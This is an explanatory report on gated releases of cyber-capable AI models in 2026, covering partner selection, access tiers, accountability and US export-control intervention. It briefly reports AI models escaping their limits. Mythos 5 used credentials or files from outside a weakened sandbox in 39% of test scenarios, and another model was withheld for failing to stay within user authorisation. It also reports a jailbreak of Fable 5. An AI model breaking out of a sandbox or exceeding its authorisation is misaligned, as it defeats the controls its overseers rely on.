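# Accountability for restricted AI releases: partner selection, monitoring, redacted safety reports and outside review

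## Restricted releases and what accountability for them means

A restricted release, also called gated access, makes an AI model available only to organisations or people with special approval, usually from the company that developed it and sometimes from a government. In the years before 2026, developers mostly sold their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to almost anyone who would pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, departed from that practice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

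*Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic restricted the model's release. Over a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. Attackers could use the model in the same way, so Anthropic limited access to eleven launch partners (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them.

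People without access to Mythos Preview could read its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The card runs to more than 240 pages, but few of its readers could check its claims by trying the model.

### The stages of a restricted release

Most later restricted releases follow the same sequence of steps as Mythos Preview, and someone might have to answer for each step separately.

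According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of the kind, to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure before staff could use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February. External testers, including government organisations, examined the model for cyber, loss-of-control, weapons and manipulation risks. When Anthropic announced the programme to the public, six weeks after internal use began, it had already picked its first partners, and many had been using the model for several weeks.

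Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is the company's own set of written rules on how much danger a model may pose and what the company must do about it. If the policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back, an outsider cannot use it to work out when Anthropic may lift the restriction. A developer can also decide to release nothing at all. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised.

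In practice, selecting partners and setting their terms of use go together. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work and also applied its ordinary usage policy. Monitoring helps a developer learn whether partners keep to such terms and whether anyone else is using the model. In April, somebody gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company now retains customers' data for 30 days by default for its Mythos models. Some customers who already had zero data retention, under which the developer stores no prompts or outputs, may keep it for now.

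Outsiders see the most when the system card is published, but even then they depend on the developer to find its own mistakes. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview, which came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A reader without access to Mythos Preview could hardly have caught the error.

The last stage of a restricted release is widening or withdrawing access. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. It said a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, to the general public. Existing Mythos users got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic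 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, worded its 2 June statement cautiously, or settled for somewhat less than it had described, and the two announcements do not show which. Within days of the release, it took both models offline to comply with a US export-control directive, so withdrawal is not always the developer's choice.

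### Who answers to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens complained that the term "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrower definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to say what it did and give its reasons. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the verdict may have consequences for the actor.

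The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist, and need not be the actor's boss. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a developer's voluntary promises may qualify. But the actor must feel bound to come forward and cannot offer whatever account it likes. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from only handing over information. He interprets consequences broadly to include bad publicity, and an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get a wrong put right.

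Transparency alone does not meet the test, because publishing something does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. By this standard, the Mythos Preview system card only provides information that others could use to hold Anthropic to account. Anthropic addressed it to the public, and a reader who found a gap in it could write to the company but had no assurance of an answer.

Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition may also apply to restricted AI releases, which resemble licensing more than ordinary selling. A company does not normally owe strangers an explanation for whom it sells software to, whereas people generally expect those who issue licences to give reasons. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get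 the most advanced tools. An organisation without approval has to defend its systems with weaker tools than approved organisations have.

The definition breaks down into four questions, which apply to any arrangement for checking a restricted release:

1. What information reaches the reviewer?
2. Against what standard does the reviewer judge it?
3. What power does the reviewer have to ask for more?
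4. What consequence follows if the reviewer is not satisfied?

Bovens only implies the question about standards, but a judgement needs a standard to be more than an opinion. The external testers of Mythos Preview were well informed because they had the model itself, but they had less power over consequences, since Anthropic fed their results into its own risk assessment and made the release decision itself. A newspaper reader with the system card has only the information the developer chose to include, no agreed standard and no power to demand more information. The only consequences for the developer are those that follow from public embarrassment.

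### What outsiders can check after a general release

When a developer releases a model to everybody, many outsiders scrutinize it. Users find failures that no test team thought of. Academics rerun the developer's tests and invent harder ones. Journalists can try the model themselves and find thousands of other users. Competitors have the skill and the motive to dispute the developer's numbers. None of these people can compel the developer to do anything, so they score badly on the last two questions. Their strength is that the developer did not choose them and cannot easily stop them.

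Restricting a release removes most of this, starting with outsiders' ability to repeat the developer's tests. In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that a model should stay inside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it holds up. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and a group called Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Anyone else needs Anthropic's approval to repeat the sandbox test on Mythos.

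Outsiders can learn a good deal about Mythos 5.2, the restricted model, from Fable 5.2, which is open to all and is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. But they cannot examine how Mythos behaves on the tasks that Fable's safeguards block, such as writing exploits, and those tasks are the reason for the restriction.

Restricted releases also make it harder to compare different companies' models. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, Anthropic reports scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that the two companies' scores come from different tasks. If both models were public, a graduate student could run them on the same tasks over a weekend, but because they are restricted, the student would need approval from both companies. Anthropic also cites a security firm which found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six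 of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Because the firm is unnamed, readers can't ask it how it counted the bugs.

Partners can test the model, and they include Google, a direct competitor of the developer, which had Mythos Preview from the first day. But partners also have reasons to avoid criticising the model in public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to it through their cloud services, and a smaller partner that hopes to get the next model will presumably be reluctant to criticise this one.

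Some evidence reaches the public without the developer's help, because the software that these models examine is often public. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison checked Anthropic's claim about a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). He found a matching fix dated 25 March on the project's list of corrections, traced it through the public history of the code, and saw that the lines around it were about 27 years old. This supports the claim that the bug was real, old and now repaired, but it doesn't show whether the model found the bug unaided or how many false alarms it also raised.

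### The case for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this information private. A list of partners shows attackers whom to target, since anyone who steals a partner's login may gain access to the model. Attackers could also infer from the list whose systems are being thoroughly checked and whose are not. A precise description of a safeguard tells them what to avoid. Test details can be even more dangerous, because convincing evidence that a model finds dangerous flaws includes the flaws themselves. Delaying disclosure also gives defenders time to fix flaws before similar models become widespread. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

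Willison, who was not a partner and lost out under the arrangement, found the trade reasonable. He also said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. These views are compatible, since a developer can have a good reason for secrecy and also benefit from it.

The argument is strongest for unpatched flaws, where Anthropic found a decent compromise. For many of the flaws it could not yet describe, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can work back from the hash to the text or find a second text that gives the same hash. Once a fix is out, Anthropic reveals the description and anybody can recompute the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had that exact description in April. It doesn't prove who or what found the flaw, or anything about findings that Anthropic chose not to hash. Still, the secrecy lasts only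 until a fix is out, and Anthropic cannot change its claim in the meantime.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for partner names, at least those of large firms with their own security staff. Anthropic itself published eleven partner names and evidently judged the risk acceptable. The argument may be stronger for a small supplier of hospital software. Whether to disclose safeguards is harder to judge. An attacker gains from knowing what a filter looks for, but people outside the company can't know how good the filter is if none of them has been able to attack it.

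These arguments against telling the public are much weaker as arguments against telling a reviewer. Bovens's definition does not require the forum to be public, and a developer can show an auditor its partner list under a confidentiality agreement without showing it to criminals. This has drawbacks, since each additional reader could leak the information and the public must trust the reviewer to be diligent. But the risk that attackers might read a disclosure does not by itself justify a release that nobody independent has examined.

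### Earlier cases and the releases of 2026

Restricted releases predate Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generated text, but at first published only a small version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in steps until the full model came out that November. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, called the general approach "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface the developer controls instead of receiving the software itself. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from public use altogether. He adds that OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do and held it back on general principle, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

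Restricted releases became more common during 2026 and took new forms. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name and whom the Trump administration had approved individually, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The release was confined to the United States, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing. An access tier is a level of approval that determines which model a customer gets and which safeguards the developer relaxes. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under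 its own safety framework, up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched the model. Google's Fairwind programme admits only approved teams within each organisation and forbids them to resell or share access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

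Anthropic has moved furthest from a closed list. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that by late August the company had opened Mythos 5 in public beta to eligible business customers through a code-scanning product. Mythos 5.1 followed around the start of September, judging by the date that mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* gives for its public twin, Fable 5.1. Since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the newest version. Open applications are likely to shift complaints from who was among the 50 hand-picked partners to who was turned down and why.

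On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During the pause, any newer Anthropic model that reaches outsiders will presumably be a restricted release. The table lists the main restricted releases up to the end of November, but it is not complete.

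| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 11 named launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview, widened | About 150 more organisations, subject to security requirements | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Axios |
| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5, partly restored after suspension | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | AsiaOne |
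| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About 20 customers with US government approval | AsiaOne |
| By 24 August | Claude Mythos 5, widened | Eligible Claude Enterprise customers, through Claude Security | Mboizi |
| About 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Vetted organisations | mythos.one |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Selected cybersecurity partners in the Fairwind programme | Business Today |
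| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1, widened | Security teams that apply and qualify, in three access tiers | Anthropic |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Selected Daybreak Red customers | NDTV |
| 5 November | GPT-5.6 Cyber (OpenAI), widened | All Daybreak Red customers | NDTV |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Organisations that pass cyber or life-sciences verification, and Claude Enterprise customers through Claude Security | Help Net Security |

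## How developers choose who gets access

Developers decide who may use a restricted model by inviting organisations or taking applications. Anthropic started with invitations in April and opened its Mythos models to applicants in October. OpenAI has relied mainly on applications.

### Invitations to Project Glasswing

The eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing supply much of the software that an ordinary office depends on. Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems and browsers, and the Linux Foundation supports the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power from their data centres. Broadcom and Nvidia design chips, Cisco makes network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. JPMorganChase is a bank and, unlike the others, mainly uses software instead of supplying it. Anthropic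 said only that the other 40-odd organisations "build or maintain critical software infrastructure".

Anthropic described its criteria most fully in June, when it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Some work in industries that had few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many are vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations rely on. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

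Anthropic words only the security requirements as a condition. It describes the possible harm from an attack as something its chosen partners have in common, not as a threshold that entitles an organisation to join. Anthropic did not define "catastrophic" or explain how it estimated the number of people affected. A reader can't tell whether it would put a hospital records system with five million patients, where an attack could kill people, ahead of a photo app, where an attack might merely annoy 100 million. Some partners must fall below 100 million, because the figure applies only to "most" of them, and Anthropic hasn't said what qualified the rest.

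Anthropic has not published the security requirements, the full list of partners or the number of organisations it refused. Its two announcements name eleven of about 200 partners. The public learned from the press that the June group included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Axios reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access. Some presumably failed, but outsiders don't know how many, or whether the reason was poor security, low importance or a lack of contacts.

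Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June Glasswing had room for at most about one in a thousand of them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company was still working with the US government to expand Glasswing in August, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and have strict security controls.

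### Applications to Anthropic

Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program to let security professionals get past the safeguards on its public models, which sometimes blocked legitimate work. The programme had a single level of approval. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible. On 6 October Anthropic split the programme into three access tiers and added its Mythos models. The table gives the current terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team, in the second row, attacks computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

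| Access tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Security controls the organisation must attest to | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days (stricter from 15 December) | No default limit | Two days |
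| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | All of the above, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Up to 25 | None |

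An individual proves who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires proof of competence. A security-testing firm needs one item from a short list:

- authority to issue numbers in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams
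- a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw
- a recognised testing accreditation

A smaller firm with none of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its testing services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. In-house and government teams have their own lists of criteria.

Much of this evidence is public, so outsiders could repeat Anthropic's check. Anthropic asks for links to registers and certification directories, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The security controls are harder to verify because applicants vouch for their own. Anthropic also says that fitting one of the descriptions doesn't guarantee approval, and it doesn't say what else might lead it to refuse.

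Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems of this kind and list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough on its own. When Anthropic introduced the tiers, it announced that all existing members of Project Glasswing would move into Specialized Access. It did not say whether they had to meet the same requirements as new applicants, and a member that had only scanned its own code for bugs might struggle to meet them.

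### Applications to OpenAI

OpenAI called its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber in May and now calls it Daybreak. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, for an ordinary user, but wrote one for an approved user. It refused when the approved user asked it to try the exploit on a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, wrote a program for attacking live targets, which it then tried out on a local test service.

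OpenAI now has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and vulnerability research.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
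| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals, companies and governments apply by separate routes. OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, their cybersecurity experience, their planned work and the account they will use. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI gave them until 1 September to set up a physical security key, which is much harder to steal than a password. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their staff use a phishing-resistant login method.

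OpenAI then decides based on factors "such as" identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It doesn't say how it weighs these factors or what other factors there are. It says a contract or purchase "alone" does not guarantee access, which leaves open whether a large contract helps.

OpenAI gave the same four factors in an earlier version of its terms, when GPT-5.5 was its main model and an independent researcher could apply for fewer refusals on it. Individuals cannot apply for Red, and Blue makes no difference on GPT-6.2, so an approved individual now gets the same GPT-6.2 as everybody else. OpenAI may well have good reasons for this change, since newer models are more dangerous, but nobody could have predicted it from the four factors. OpenAI adds that some individuals may have Red "as an exception", without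 saying who grants exceptions or why.

Applicants may also learn little from a refusal. After its own error disrupted some individuals' access, OpenAI asked them to verify again and said it would judge them by its current requirements. In a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user complained that they had held Blue for more than a month, but when they reapplied they were told "your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". This single account is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, the user could not tell whether the problem was identity verification or eligibility.

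### Importance and trustworthiness

Invitations work well when time is short. Anthropic had partners scanning their code weeks before it announced the model, which it could hardly have done with an open call. Invitations also let it approach maintainers who would never have thought of applying. But an organisation that Anthropic never considered has no decision to challenge. And once Glasswing was public, organisations began lobbying for access, which favours those that already know somebody at the company.

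Under an application scheme, anyone can read the rules, and refused applicants know they were refused. Anthropic also lets applicants download a copy of what they submitted. The drawbacks are that applicants must fill out paperwork and attackers can read the rules too.

The two kinds of scheme also use different criteria. Glasswing's published criteria mostly concern how much damage an attack on the partner's code would cause. Applicants to Anthropic's application programme and Daybreak mainly have to show that they are who they claim to be, do genuine security work and can keep the model out of the wrong hands. A small firm of professional testers can pass those checks even if hardly anyone depends on it, while a water company that serves a whole city may fail them.

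In June 2025, ten months before Glasswing, policy researchers proposed using both measures, as part of a strategy they called differential access. They rated each defender on criticality, meaning how much other organisations and essential services depend on it, and on maturity, which covers both its security and its ability to put AI tools to use. Any defender would first have to meet a minimum standard, with no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee its staff's use of the model, and a record of resolving security incidents. The researchers then picked out three groups:

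- **Keystone defenders** are both critical and mature, like the makers of major operating systems. They come first.
- **Low-maturity critical actors**, such as many energy and water companies, are also a top priority, but need help with security and adoption. The researchers suggested reaching many of them through their equipment makers and security suppliers.
- **Force multipliers** are mature but less critical, like independent security researchers and academic groups. They come second, and they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

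OpenAI's treatment of individuals follows the last of these suggestions fairly closely, whether or not the company had it in mind. By contrast, Anthropic has so far let individuals apply for Defense Access to Mythos 5.2. The researchers' scheme would not settle such differences, because it sets no numerical thresholds and its placements are only illustrations.

### What the rules leave out after approval

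Published access rules tend to cover admission better than what happens afterwards. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Of the 15 programmes considered, ten met the study's conditions, and six of those were run by AI developers. Nine of the ten stated at least one eligibility criterion, but six did not say how long access lasts. Between five and seven, depending on how the coder read the terms, did not say who is liable for how the access is used. Seven reported nothing about how much recipients used their access or what resulted from it.

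Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for institutions but found only three, so the entry rules were more open than she had assumed. Her numbers are approximate because AI models coded the data in two separate passes, and the results often differed on liability. She is the only author and has access through one of the programmes. Most of the ten offer credits or seats for ordinary models, and only Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists closely resembles a restricted release. That programme does set a term, which is a year for standard access and about half a year for high-risk access. In describing its cyber programme, Anthropic gives no term and says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

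### Partners with a stake in the developer

The main criticism of Glasswing is that Anthropic gave its best model to companies it does business with. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, and Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest as well. Partners can also become large customers, because once their free credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost them $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most powerful models while both consider going public. 9to5Mac noted that Anthropic announced the June expansion a day after disclosing its plans for a stock-market listing.

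One reply is that these companies maintain the world's most widely used software, so any sensible list would include them. A rough test is possible because the researchers who proposed differential access named examples of keystone defenders long before Anthropic announced its partners. Those examples include seven of the eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Linux. Investment also can't explain why Apple or the Linux Foundation was included. The reply therefore seems right about most of the famous names, and a developer with no investors would probably have chosen much the same launch partners.

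It is less convincing about everyone else. Favouritism would matter most in close cases, where two organisations are about equally important and only one gets a place. The researchers' examples also included Oracle and Cloudflare, neither of which is among the eleven. Either could be among the 40 unnamed organisations, but the public has no way to find out. To test for favouritism, somebody would have to compare the organisations Anthropic accepted with similar ones it refused, and see whether investors and big customers were accepted more often. Nobody outside can do this without knowing which organisations were refused.

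CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with smaller security companies, and early access to a better model may help them build better products. If developers give suppliers access because their products are widely used, the market leaders get another advantage over their rivals. This may still be the right choice in an emergency, when protecting the most people quickly matters more than fair competition, but it is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement.

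### Three applicants

Suppose that three organisations want to use a restricted model.

The first is a large cloud company. It easily meets Glasswing's criteria on harm, since an attack on its code could affect hundreds of millions of people, and it almost certainly has good security. It could apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access with a security certificate and details of its testing team, and to OpenAI for Daybreak Red. Anthropic allows no more than 75 users in Red Team Access, and would require a separate approval before the company used the model to protect its customers' systems. None of the published criteria mention conflicts of interest, so if the company is also an investor in the developer, a reader can't tell whether the investment would help its application, hurt it or make no difference.

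The second applicant is a pair of volunteers who maintain a small piece of open-source software that runs on a billion phones. They meet Glasswing's criteria on harm as clearly as the cloud company does. But they might not meet the security requirements, which are unpublished, so they can't find out in advance. In April Anthropic directed open-source maintainers to a separate programme, and it has since said that maintainers of critical projects would be a priority. Each volunteer can now apply individually for Defense Access with a passport and a phone. They can't apply for Red Team Access, which is for organisations. At OpenAI each can apply for Blue, but this brings no benefit on GPT-6.2. OpenAI also offers a code-scanning tool to "selected maintainers of critical projects", without defining "critical".

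Caution about small projects is reasonable. In 2024, somebody who had spent about two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, used that trust to plant a backdoor. An AI developer that approved maintainers only because their code was important could have given that person a powerful hacking tool. The volunteers' case for access depends on how much the importance of their code can make up for weak proof of trustworthiness, which the published criteria don't specify.

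The third is a water company in Chile with three million customers. That is far below 100 million, but some of Glasswing's partners are presumably below it too, and the June expansion covered both water companies and foreign organisations. The company may well have old equipment and few security staff. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, so the company could apply for that if its logins and access keys met the standard. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme terms list eligible countries, although the developers' general rules about where they offer their services presumably still apply. To test its pump controls by attacking them, the company might need Specialized Access, and the US government would help review that application. Nothing published explains how the government would weigh a foreign utility's needs.

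The water company might do better without direct access. Since August, Anthropic has been working with security suppliers to build Mythos into their products, so that a customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic considers this much less risky than letting the customer use the model directly. The water company would then need a supplier with such a product, and Anthropic would have to vet the supplier rather than the water company.

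### A rule that outsiders could check

A selection rule is checkable if two people who don't know each other can apply it to the same file and usually reach the same decision. To make that possible, a developer would have to state:

- how it measures importance, for example by the number of people who depend on the applicant's software, where the number comes from and what the minimum is;
- which security controls it requires, who verifies them, and whether great importance can make up for a missing one;
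- which countries' organisations are eligible, and which governments have a say;
- who decides when the applicant is an investor, a supplier or a large customer of the developer;
- who can grant exceptions, and on what grounds;
- how long approval lasts, and what reasons a refused applicant will receive.

The developer could also publish the number of applications, approvals, exceptions and refusals in each tier, with the refusals sorted by reason. These figures would not reveal any partner's name. Some signs of fraud would have to stay secret, but an outside reviewer could see them in confidence. An independent body could decide the cases in which the developer has a financial interest. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

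Anthropic's evidence list for security-testing firms is already close to this standard. It names the registers and accreditations that count, and anyone can look up whether a firm is on those registers or holds those accreditations. It mainly lacks a list of reasons Anthropic might still turn down a firm that qualifies.

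## How the US government came to choose who gets access

In April and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves who could use their restricted models. By the end of June, the US government was approving customers for both companies.

In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that more than 60 of President Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before their release. The prevailing view in the White House, though, was that light regulation would help America win the AI race. Trump called off a first signing of an executive order on the subject, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June offers the government an early look at new models but disclaims any power to license them.

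### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a process with four steps:

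1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
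4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get early access to promote "secure innovation" and make critical infrastructure safer.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although some press accounts, including AsiaOne's, describe them as the 30 days before public release. If partners again get a model weeks before its announcement, as many did with Mythos Preview, the government could have it well over a month before the public hears of it.

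The order doesn't define a trusted partner or require anybody to publish the list of partners. It has no deadline for choosing them, no rule for disagreements between the developer and the government, and no duty to give refused organisations a reason. It also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold. The public also will not get to comment on a draft, as it usually can when a US agency sets a standard. The lawyers found it notable that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the final say. They warned that companies could come to feel obliged to join the voluntary framework, and that the trusted-partner list could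 give some companies a competitive advantage.

Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days after the signing.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

US export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology, and they can cover sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a government letter applying such controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic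 could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable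 ones identified the same flaws. Every model it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But it named the models, which were already on the market, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the government's action had a factual basis.

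Surprisingly, the government restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards. It approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June, while Fable stayed offline until 1 July. The jailbreak may explain this order. Anthropic can offer Fable to the public only if its safeguards hold, whereas the safety of Mythos depends mainly on who uses it. Officials could approve a short list of American defenders faster than they could become satisfied with a filter that hundreds of millions of people might try to bypass.

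Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X that the controls had been relaxed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them for both models. In the same post, it said it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign. So Anthropic did not regain sole control of its partner list when the legal ban ended.

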